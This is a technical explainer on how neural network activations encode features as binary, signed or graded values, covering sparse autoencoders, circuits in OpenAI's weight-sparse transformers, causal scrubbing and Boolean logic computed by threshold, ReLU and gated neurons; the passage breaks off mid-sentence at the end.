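# Binary, signed and graded features in neural network activations

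## Features, activation values and the three encodings

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers. The numbers it holds partway through a computation carry information about properties of that input, such as whether a text is in French or a bracket is still open. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks call such a property a feature. A network can encode a feature in different ways. In a binary encoding, the number is either zero or clearly above zero, and how far above doesn't matter. In a signed encoding, positive and negative values stand for opposite properties. In a graded encoding, the exact size of the number matters. The encoding affects what the rest of the network can compute from the feature, how many features fit into one list of numbers, and what a researcher can conclude when a value rises from 2 to 3. Most of the evidence comes from transformers,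 the type of network behind today's language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table it learned during training. Each token's list, called its activation vector, then passes through a stack of layers. Pythia-1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and vectors with 2,048 entries. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The vector is therefore the sum of the token's starting numbers and what every layer so far has added, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) discusses the proposal to treat the residual stream as a communication channel, in which one layer stores information that a later layer uses. After the last layer,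 the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

A typical layer has two parts. The first, attention, carries information from one token to another. An attention head computes three short vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It measures how well the current token's query matches the key of each token so far by taking their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The better a token's key matches, the larger the share of its value that the head adds to the current token's residual stream.

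The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), consists of neurons and handles each token separately. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the total through an activation function. ReLU, the simplest common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron also has a fixed vector, which the MLP multiplies by the neuron's output and adds to the residual stream. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, a set of teaching slides by Işık (2026), illustrates this with the name Michael Jordan. Neurons test the vector for "Michael", for "Jordan" and for the two together, and their combined output adds the information that he plays basketball. In the slides, each neuron outputs one for yes or zero for no, but ReLU can also output other positive numbers. For example, a total of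 3.7 stays 3.7.

### A feature as a direction

It would be convenient if every neuron stood for one feature. In language models that seems to be rare, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) took apart in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responded to academic citations, to dialogue in English, to web requests and to Korean. Both groups therefore look for features among directions. A direction is a vector $d$ of length one that may mix any number of neurons, and the working assumption is that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

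$$x \approx b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots = b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $b$ is an offset that stays the same for every input. The directions $d_i$ are fixed once training ends, so only the activation values $a_i$ change from token to token. For example, if the vectors have two entries, the offset is zero, and the directions are $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1)$, then activation values of 2 and −1 give $x = (2, -1)$. The inner product of $x$ with each direction recovers that feature's activation value, 2 for the first and −1 for the second. The recovery is exact because the two directions are at right angles. The directions of single neurons are always at right angles because, as Bau Lab's *Geometry of Distributed Representations* explains, each has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. The directions that seem to represent features are in general not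 at right angles.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) spells out the formula's two claims, that features combine by addition and that a feature present more intensely appears as the same direction scaled up. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where king minus man plus woman is close to queen. Neither claim requires a feature to be a single direction. Anthropic suggests that if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some reason to regard the days of the week as one feature spread over several dimensions. One number cannot describe such a feature, so whether the value is binary, signed or graded is a separate question for each direction.

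### Three kinds of activation value

The sum does not restrict what kind of number $a_i$ is. Wattenberg and Viégas define it as the weight of the feature, "or sometimes just presence or absence". These definitions differ because a weight can take more than two values.

A binary feature has two meaningful states, on and off, and further variation in its value does not matter downstream. Similarly, a doorbell rings the same whether the visitor presses hard or gently. The two states can have values other than 0 and 1. For example, a feature whose value is around 0.3 when off and between 4 and 9 when on is still binary, as long as later layers treat all values in that range alike.

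With a signed feature, positive and negative values stand for opposite properties and zero stands for neither. In a committee vote, for example, +1 is a vote in favour, −1 is a vote against and 0 is an abstention. The neutral value matters because the sign of a number depends on where one puts the zero, so having a negative value doesn't by itself make a feature signed. Suppose a switch has values 0 and 1 along the direction $d$. Moving $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ into the offset $b$ changes the switch's values to −½ and +½ but leaves every activation vector unchanged.

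A graded feature's size carries information beyond its presence or sign. For example, a fuel gauge shows whether a tank is half full or only an eighth full. A feature can also be both signed and graded, like a bank balance, whose sign shows credit or debt and whose size shows the amount.

### Values, meanings and uses

Discussions of these encodings tend to conflate three questions: which values occur, whether both signs carry meaning, and whether later layers use the differences between values. A researcher can answer the first with a histogram of the activation values at each token across many texts. To answer the second, the researcher has to examine the texts that produce positive values and those that produce negative ones, and judge whether the two groups are opposites. They may be unrelated, or the negative values may be an accidental by-product of other features.

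A histogram of a feature's values doesn't show how later layers use them. Suppose a feature's value $a$ varies smoothly from 0 to 8, so that the feature appears graded. Suppose also that one neuron in the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(a)$, another computes $\text{ReLU}(a - 1)$, and the layer adds the first output to the residual stream and subtracts the second. The difference rises with $a$ up to 1 and then stays at 1. Values of 2 and 8 therefore produce the same result, and any value above 1 counts as "on" for this part of the network. Another neuron may still use the full value, so whether the feature is graded can depend on which part of the network uses it. A histogram can also have two clear peaks even if no later layer uses the feature.

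To find out what later layers use, one has to intervene on the activation value. One replaces the value $a$ with another value $a'$ by adding $(a' - a)d$ to the activation vector, leaves everything else alone and measures how the output changes. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) requires more of an explanation than showing that a feature is active exactly when some concept is present. One must also explain why the feature is active to that degree, or claim that the degree has no significance. The second claim can be tested by swapping values that supposedly mean the same thing, such as a 4 and a 9. If the claim is true, the swap should not harm the model's performance.

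For a signed feature, the corresponding test is to flip the sign and see whether the output shifts towards the opposite property. For a graded feature, it is to try several sizes and see whether the effect changes with them. Gao and colleagues ask that the substituted value come from the range the network produces. The histogram is useful here because it shows that range, and a value far outside it can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the feature.

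A null result from an intervention also needs careful interpretation. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a hypothetical layer that copies information about the previous token into the current one along a different direction. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property off activation vectors, might detect toxic language through the copy. Subtracting the copied direction may still change the model's output very little, because the original remains and has most of the effect. Bricken and colleagues want a good decomposition to describe which inputs activate a feature and how changing its value affects later layers, and they want the two descriptions to agree.

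### More features than dimensions

Among vectors with $n$ entries, at most $n$ directions can be at right angles to each other, but a network may have use for many more features than that. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent the extra features by using directions that are not quite at right angles. This causes interference, an error in reading one feature that comes from other active features. Suppose we add a third feature with direction $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ to the two-entry example, and only the first feature is active, with value 2. The vector is $(2, 0)$, and its inner product with $d_3$ is 1.2, although the third feature is absent. With thousands of entries, far more directions can be nearly at right angles, and the errors shrink. The errors also do less damage when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active together.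 A neuron can remove a small error. In this example, $\text{ReLU}(x \cdot d_3 - 1.5)$ gives zero. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial sparse data do store features this way, but said it was very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. Their artificial features were one-sided and graded by construction, zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still treats superposition in large models as a hypothesis and introduces its consequences with an "if".

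### What a sparse autoencoder can and cannot show

If the features lie in superposition, nobody can read them off neuron by neuron, and someone has to find the directions first. The usual instrument is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, separate network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of a very large set. Researchers call the units latents and treat each as a candidate feature. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They give the standard version as

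$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts an offset from the activation vector $x$, computes a weighted sum for each latent and applies ReLU, which gives the list $z$ of latent values. The second equation is the decoder, which has the same form as the sum of features above. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions $d_i$, the entries of $z$ are the activation values $a_i$, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latent values. The penalty pushes most of these values to zero. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.

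ReLU cannot output a negative number, so every latent value is zero or more. TopK alone could keep a negative number, but Gao and colleagues' code also applies a ReLU. They report that this makes no visible difference to training, since the $k$ largest values are almost always positive. A more recent design, in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), includes the ReLU in its formula.

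The autoencoder tends to represent one signed feature with two latents. Let the feature's direction be $d$, and take a latent whose encoder weights and decoder column both equal $d$, with all offsets at zero. For the activation vector $+d$, the latent has the value 1 and the decoder returns $d$. For $-d$, the weighted sum is −1, ReLU turns it into 0, and the decoder returns the zero vector. With the offsets at zero, the autoencoder can rebuild $-d$ only with a second latent whose column points the opposite way. Setting $b_{\text{pre}}$ to $-d$ would let a single latent represent the states "negative", "neither" and "positive" as 0, 1 and 2. However, that latent would be active on every input where the feature is absent, which for a sparse feature is nearly all of them, and the penalty discourages such frequent activity.

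*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives ReLU, TopK and a third common choice, JumpReLU (which sets everything below a threshold to zero), as single steps of a standard method for finding sparse sums. The restriction comes from an explicit condition that each derivation needs, that no coefficient be negative. Neither the picture of features as directions nor classical sparse coding, the older technique on which SAEs build, includes this condition. One stated reason for it appears in *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses ReLU because its features should conceptually be additive. That is a preference about what features should be like, since a sum can include negative terms.

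The latents of an ordinary SAE can be zero or any positive number, so the design assumes before training that features are one-sided and graded. A histogram of the latents' values will contain no negative numbers, whatever the language model is doing. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, instead allow only zero and one. AbsTopK keeps the values largest in absolute size, so it allows both signs. Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK rebuilt vectors more accurately than TopK, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found it less accurate than TopK on activations from language and vision models.

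Allowing latents to take negative values does not determine what those values mean. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with signed latents at three places inside each of two small language models. The share of latents with a usable number of both positive and negative activations ranged from about 4 per cent to about 77 per cent, depending on the place, the model and the number of latents. In a blinded audit of the texts that produced these activations, the two sides rarely had meanings that could be named as opposites. Even so, turning a single signed latent up or down moved the model's behaviour in two directions, which a pair of supposedly opposite one-sided latents failed to do.

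## One small language model that uses all three encodings

An ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot output negative activation values, so researchers cannot use it to determine whether a language model uses them. They can often avoid this problem by studying the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI in 2025, whose features can often be read directly from the residual stream. These are small language models trained on Python code, typically with 8 layers and activation vectors of 2,048 entries. After each training step, all but the largest weights in every weight matrix are set to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

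With so few weights, each neuron reads from and writes to only a few entries of the residual stream, or channels. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels, so a single channel often serves as a feature, with the number in it as the activation value. The models also limit activity directly with an AbsTopK step at the points where layers read, compute and write. This step usually keeps the quarter of the values with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. The design therefore allows all three encodings.

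Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in dense models that predicted code equally well. Almost all of a dense model's weights are nonzero. They then chose three circuits that looked simple and worked out by hand how they function. Two of these, for closing strings and for counting brackets, together use binary, signed and graded features. These two circuits come from different models of the same type.

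### Closing a string with the right quote

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote that opened it, single or double, so predicting the closing quote after a text such as `("hello` requires information about the opening one. Two neurons in the first MLP layer provide this information through two channels. The first channel, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quote. The second, the quote type, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

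A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the final token is always the same positive number, so a token's score depends only on the detector. Suppose the opening quote scores 8 and nine other tokens score 0. Attention turns scores into shares with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total. The quote's share is

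$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 9} \approx 0.997$$

If the type value is +1, the head writes about +0.997 to the final token, which makes a closing double quote more likely. If it is −1, the head writes about −0.997, which makes a closing single quote more likely.

The key and the value need different encodings. The head has to find the opening quote whichever kind it is, so the key needs the same sign for both. If the key were the quote type, a single quote would score −8 and the head would attend almost entirely to other tokens. The value has to differ between the two quotes, and one signed number is enough for that. The detector works like a switch here, because raising the score from 8 to 12 only moves the share of attention from 0.997 to 0.9999.

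The circuit has 12 nodes (such as neurons and channel reads) and 9 connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, reports that these connections suffice for the task and that the model fails without them. Gao and colleagues also found that, across the full range of training text, the channel that receives the head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings, as expected of a signed feature. They picked this channel because it was unusually clean.

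A separate experiment tested whether changing the sign changes behaviour. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, together with bridges that translate activations between the two. They gave both models a double-quoted string, moved the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its value for a single-quoted string, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. This shows that a direction encoding quote type also affects the dense model, although the sparse model had been trained to match the dense model's computations.

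### Counting brackets by averaging

In the second task, the model has to close a list with `]` if the list is flat and with `]]` if it is a list inside another list. Three channels mark each opening bracket, and a head in an early layer adds them up into one value. The head's query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so every token gets the same score and therefore the same share. With $n$ tokens so far, each share is $1/n$. Let the value be $c$ at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and let $m$ be the number of opening brackets. The head then writes

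$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i = \frac{c\,m}{n}$$

into a single channel, which Gao and colleagues call the list depth. This channel is graded, since a nested list produces a larger value than a flat one of the same length.

The model must choose between two next tokens, so it has to turn this graded magnitude into a binary feature. A head a few layers later does this with an attention sink, a learned constant added to the softmax denominator. The sink absorbs attention that would otherwise have to go to some token. The depth channel supplies the head's query, so a token's score rises with depth. For a single token with score $s$ and a sink of strength 10, the token's share of attention is $e^s/(e^s + e^{10})$. A score of 5 gives a share of 0.007, a score of 15 gives 0.993, and higher scores bring it even closer to 1. The head writes a clearly positive value only inside nested lists, and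 that value favours `]]`.

The division by $n$ is a weakness. In the table below, $c$ is 1 and the later head responds to values above 0.15. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth value | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
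| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 15 | 0.27 | `]]` (wrong) |

The same depth value can also stand for different depths. A value of 0.10 means a flat list after 10 tokens but a nested one after 20, so the threshold cannot separate the two cases.

Gao and colleagues predicted two errors from the circuit and then produced them. Stray opening brackets in a code comment led the model to close a flat list with `]]`. Long nested lists led the full, unpruned model to choose `]` as the value in the depth channel shrank. This second error is better evidence than a histogram that the model's output depends on the size of the value.

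Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. They may therefore also average over the context, but a different mechanism could cause the same error. Some language models represent counts along a curve in several dimensions instead of as one magnitude. The sparse model's circuit is itself somewhat more complicated than this description, because the next attention layer also adds to the depth channel, apparently to amplify it. Gao and colleagues checked that the two layers' contributions were closely correlated, then left out the later layer and scaled up the first contribution to compensate.

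### A negative value without an opposite

The quote-type channel is signed, but other channels can have large negative values without being signed. In another of Gao and colleagues' bridged models, one channel is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The negative value means that the line should end in a colon, and Gao and colleagues describe no opposite property for positive values.

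One test of the channel used code ending in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. Moving the channel towards the negative value it would have after `while True`, and translating the change into the dense model, made a colon more likely, as expected, though the effect was weaker than for the quotes. A value of −5 along $d$ is the same as +5 along $-d$, so reversing the direction turns this channel into an ordinary detector with a positive "on" state. The quote type remains signed after a reversal because its positive and negative values both have a meaning.

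### Replacing every value with one of two

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) made swapping values that supposedly mean the same thing into a general test of explanations. Suppose one part of a network is thought only to check whether a number is greater than 3. Both 5 and 8 pass the check, so if the network is processing 5, replacing that part's activation with the one for 8 should not change the network's behaviour. The method makes many such swaps at once, choosing the replacements at random from inputs that are equivalent under the explanation, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. The test is demanding, and when Redwood Research applied it to its own explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, the transformer kept between 72 and 88 per cent of its performance. The most detailed version of the explanation had the lowest figure.

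This method handles graded features poorly. It only allows swaps between inputs for which the explanation gives exactly the same value, so it would rule out swapping two list depths that are merely close. Redwood Research lists this as a limitation and has experimented with a looser version.

Gao and colleagues use the simplest form of the idea, binarisation, which allows each node in a circuit only two values, a lower value $\ell$ and a higher value $r$. They insert a step function at every node that sets activations below the midpoint of the two values to $\ell$ and all others to $r$.

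To choose the starting values of $\ell$ and $r$, they try thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between the node's lowest and highest activations. For each threshold, $\ell$ is the mean of the activations below it and $r$ the mean of those above. They keep the pair that harms performance least. For example, if a node's activations are 0, 1, 7 and 8, all three thresholds give $\ell = 0.5$ and $r = 7.5$, so 7 and 8 both become 7.5. During a further round of training, they then gradually change the node's activations from their original values to those given by the sharp step.

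Each node gets its own two values, so a signed node could pass the test with −1 and +1. The binary autoencoders of Quirke and colleagues allow only zero and one. The quote type has a third state, near zero, for tokens that are not quotes, and the step would have to merge it with one of the other two. This might do little harm in the string circuit, because the head gives those tokens almost no attention. Passing the test therefore shows that two values are enough for the task, which is weaker than showing that a feature is binary wherever the model uses it.

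Gao and colleagues report that they can often binarise a circuit and still have it perform its task. The results are very noisy, but binarising tends to harm circuits less when the model has more total parameters and the same number of nonzero weights. They report the loss averaged over all tasks, so we can't tell from the trend whether a particular node, such as the quote detector, can be binarised without losing the task's performance.

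With the total number of parameters fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but harder to binarise, so a small circuit can still contain magnitudes that need explaining. Gao and colleagues do not explain this tradeoff. One possibility is that a model with very few connections encodes several levels in one channel because this takes fewer connections than using several on-off channels.

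Some nodes are hard to binarise although their meaning is clear. One node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful values: one for tokens outside any list, one for tokens inside a single list and one for tokens inside a nested list. The values of other nodes, especially attention keys, increase steadily through the text, so that a head attends more to recent tokens. If the attention score rises by 0.1 with each token, a token 20 places back gets $e^{-2}$, or about 14 per cent, of the attention that the newest token gets. Binarising these nodes would replace this gradual preference with a single split between early and late tokens.

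The circuits only partly meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that values that supposedly have the same meaning are interchangeable for some tasks but by no means all.

### From pruned circuits to whole models

A circuit can also misrepresent the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks in English. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in most cases. But pruning sometimes changed a feature's encoding. One node was negative for female names in the pruned circuit but positive for male names in the full model. Another had a sign that depended on the gender of the first name in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its value at the final token did not depend on that name. Pruning even found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got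 more than 95 per cent of cases right on a nonsense task, in which the next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one.

Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. Drori thinks using the average may give more faithful circuits. Evidence from outside the pruned model supports the two circuits explained by hand. The bracket errors appeared in the complete model, and the output channel for quotes kept its signs across ordinary training text. The binarisation results lack such support because they concern only pruned circuits.

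Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, later tested one of Gao and colleagues' models without limiting the test to chosen tasks. They removed one MLP weight at a time, and a language model wrote a short rule for where in the text the removal mattered. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied brought back most of the lost performance on new text. About 15 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed, compared with 1.5 per cent and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. The rules are yes-or-no conditions for where a weight matters, so they don't show whether the size of its effect carries information.

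The models are also very different from the ones people use. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, and they have not kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their tasks have only two possible answers and follow simple rules. The design may also favour clear "off" states, since AbsTopK sets three quarters of the values to exactly zero where it applies. This is probably not the only cause, because the residual stream has no such limit and its values still became more concentrated in a few channels as Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser.

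## Logic with zero-one, plus-minus-one and graded values

In the bracket circuit, an attention head turns a graded depth value into a yes-or-no feature. A model can then combine such features. A rule such as "inside a string and at the end of a line" needs AND, and other rules need OR or NOT. How a layer computes these operations depends on the numbers that stand for true and false. The zero-one code uses 1 for true and 0 for false, and the sign code uses +1 and −1 instead. O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* switches between the two codes as convenient, but a neural network may need extra computation to switch.

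### Threshold units in both codes

A threshold unit is the simplest unit that can do logic. It adds a bias to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs true if the total is above zero and false otherwise. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) traces the logical study of neural networks to McCulloch and Pitts, who described networks of such units in 1943. In the table below, $a$ and $b$ are inputs in the zero-one code, and $s$ and $t$ are the same inputs in the sign code.

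| Function | Zero-one code: true when | Sign code: true when |
|---|---|---|
| AND | $a + b - 1.5 > 0$ | $s + t - 1 > 0$ |
| OR | $a + b - 0.5 > 0$ | $s + t + 1 > 0$ |
| NOT | $0.5 - a > 0$ | $-s > 0$ |

The formula $s = 2a - 1$ turns a zero-one value into a sign, and $a = (s+1)/2$ turns it back. Substituting this into the total of any threshold unit, with inputs $b_i$, weights $w_i$ and bias $c$, gives

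$$\sum_i w_i b_i + c = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{2}\, s_i + \Big(c + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\Big)$$

The right-hand side is again a weighted sum plus a constant, so a single threshold unit can compute the same functions in either code. For example, the zero-one total for AND, $a + b - 1.5$, becomes $(s + t - 1)/2$, which is above zero exactly when $s + t - 1$ is.

XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, is out of reach in both codes. In the zero-one code, a unit for XOR would have to satisfy

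$$w_1 + c > 0, \qquad w_2 + c > 0, \qquad c \le 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0$$

A single threshold unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and bias $c$ cannot compute XOR on zero-one inputs. The two conditions for a true output add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$, but the two for a false output add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$, so no choice of weights and bias satisfies all four. Using inputs of plus and minus one doesn't help, because the conversion only changes the weights and the bias.

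### What the choice of code changes

The conversion moves half the sum of the weights into the bias, so some functions need a bias in one code but not in the other. A majority vote among $n$ features, with $n$ odd, needs a bias of $-n/2$ in the zero-one code and none in the sign code. NOT also needs a bias only in the zero-one code, where a unit without one has a total of 0 when all its inputs are false and so can't output true. In the sign code, reversing all the inputs of a unit without a bias reverses its total. The outputs of NOT and majority also reverse when their inputs do, but AND and OR give the same output for $(1, -1)$ as for $(-1, 1)$. Without a bias, both of those totals must be exactly zero, which leaves AND and OR no margin.

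Zero means false in the zero-one code, but in the sign code it favours neither answer, as when the quote-type feature is 0 outside a string. However, the threshold units in the table do not treat zero as missing information. If both inputs are 0, the OR unit's total is 1, so it outputs true although neither input is true.

No other weights would fix this. A unit that outputs true whenever at least one input is +1 must do so for $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which requires $w_1 - w_2 + c > 0$ and $-w_1 + w_2 + c > 0$. Adding these inequalities gives $c > 0$. But the total for $(0, 0)$ is $c$, which must not be positive because neither input is +1. If the model instead stores "double quote" and "single quote" as separate zero-one features, and does the same for the other property, an ordinary OR unit is enough.

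A signed feature that is always either +1 or −1 is never inactive, so it can interfere with the reading of other features at every token. Suppose a model stores 1,000 features, each true at 1 per cent of tokens. At a typical token, about 10 of them are nonzero in the zero-one code and all 1,000 are nonzero in the sign code. If their directions are nearly at right angles, the activation vector is about ten times as long in the sign code. If the inner product of any two directions is +0.05 or −0.05 at random, the typical interference in reading one feature is about $0.05 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.16$ in the zero-one code and $0.05 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 1.6$ in the sign code, where true and false are only 2 apart.

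Most of the interference in the sign code is the same for every token, however. This follows from writing the signs as zero-one values:

$$\sum_i s_i d_i = 2\sum_i b_i d_i - \sum_i d_i$$

The last sum is fixed, so a bias can cancel its effect on any one reading. This leaves an error of about 0.32 for a gap of 2, the same ratio as 0.16 to 1. A model could also avoid the extra length by leaving the fixed sum out of the vector, but then false would be 0 and true would be 2, which is the zero-one code scaled up by two.

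### XOR as a product of signs

The sign code has a simple formula for XOR. The product $st$ is +1 when the two signs agree and −1 when they differ, so with +1 as true,

$$\text{XOR}(s, t) = -st$$

In O'Donnell's 2012 lecture notes, a bit $b$ becomes the sign $(-1)^b$, so −1 means true and the XOR of two signs $s$ and $t$ is their product $st$. This extends to any number of inputs, since the product is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are true. If +1 means true instead, XOR is $-st$, which converts to $a + b - 2ab$ in the zero-one code and so still contains a product.

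O'Donnell proves that every function of signs has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of products, in which no product contains the same input twice. This is the function's Fourier expansion. The expansion of AND is

$$\text{AND}(s, t) = -\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}t + \tfrac{1}{2}st$$

Each coefficient is the average, over all input combinations, of the function times the corresponding product. AND has a coefficient of ½ on $s$ because it agrees with $s$ on three of the four combinations. XOR has a coefficient of 0 on both $s$ and $t$ because it agrees with each on two of the four. If the four combinations are equally common, knowing just $s$ or just $t$ therefore doesn't help predict XOR. Theorists also use this expansion to study transformers, as in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026).

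### Neurons that multiply and neurons that do not

Many language models have MLP neurons that can multiply. Unlike an ordinary neuron, a gated neuron computes two weighted sums, $g$ and $h$. It applies an activation function to $g$ and multiplies the result by $h$. In the popular SwiGLU version, its output is

$$\text{Swish}(g) \cdot h, \qquad \text{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives OLMo and Llama as examples of models with SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

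Without the activation function, the layer is called bilinear, and one neuron with $g = s$ and $h = -t$ outputs exactly $-st$. With SwiGLU, the same neuron gets the signs right but not the sizes, because Swish(1) is about 0.73 and Swish(−1) is about −0.27. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) report in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that bilinear layers perform competitively.

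| $s$ | $t$ | XOR | SwiGLU neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −0.73 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +0.73 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +0.27 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.27 |

Unlike XOR, the neuron gives a different result when $s$ and $t$ are swapped. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, attributes this asymmetry to the activation function being applied to only one factor. Adding a second neuron removes the asymmetry. Since $\text{Swish}(s) - \text{Swish}(-s) = s$, the two neurons' outputs, $\text{Swish}(s)\cdot(-t)$ and $\text{Swish}(-s)\cdot t$, sum to exactly $-st$.

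An MLP without gates can only approximate the product of two activation values. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer components, do this with three neurons that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

$$xy \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big(\text{GELU}(x+y) - \text{GELU}(x) - \text{GELU}(y)\big)$$

The approximation is accurate only for small values. For $x = y = 0.1$ it gives about 0.0099 instead of 0.01, but for $x = y = 1$ it gives 0.34 instead of 1.

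XOR on bits is easier than general multiplication because the output only has to be right at four points. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

$$\text{XOR}(a, b) = \text{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

As $a + b$ goes from 0 to 1 to 2, XOR goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. A single ReLU neuron can't compute this. Its output is positive exactly when its total is, so the contradiction for threshold units applies to it too.

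Yang and colleagues compute any function of $m$ bits in a single MLP layer by giving each row of the truth table its own neuron. For the row $(1, 0, 1)$, the neuron is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1)$, which outputs 1 on that row and 0 on the other seven. The layer then adds up the outputs of the neurons for the rows where the function is true. A function of ten bits can take 1,024 neurons this way, though a ten-way AND needs only one.

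ReLU neurons can also handle the sign code, although they never output −1. A layer can compute the AND of two signs $s$ and $t$ as $2\,\text{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{s+t}{2}\big) - 1$, where the layer's output bias supplies the −1.

### Graded values in the same neurons

When $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ computes AND exactly. The inputs may also lie between 0 and 1, either because a feature is graded or because interference has turned a 1 into a 0.9. The output then follows a version of fuzzy logic, in which statements such as "this person is tall" have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* describes three basic forms of AND, which give the same output when the inputs are 0 or 1 but can differ for values in between.

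| Form of AND | Formula | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Ten values of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min(a, b)$ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product | $ab$ | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The last form of AND, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, is the same function as $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) builds on the more general result that ReLU networks with integer weights and biases, and with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, compute exactly the functions that formulas of Łukasiewicz logic can express.

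If two statements are each 90 per cent likely, the chance that both are true is between 80 and 90 per cent, and is 81 per cent if they are independent. The Łukasiewicz AND is cautious because it gives the lowest value in this range, 80 per cent.

The ten values of 0.9 show how errors build up. Suppose each input falls short of 1 by a small amount, $e_1$ or $e_2$. As long as the result is not negative, the neuron adds the shortfalls:

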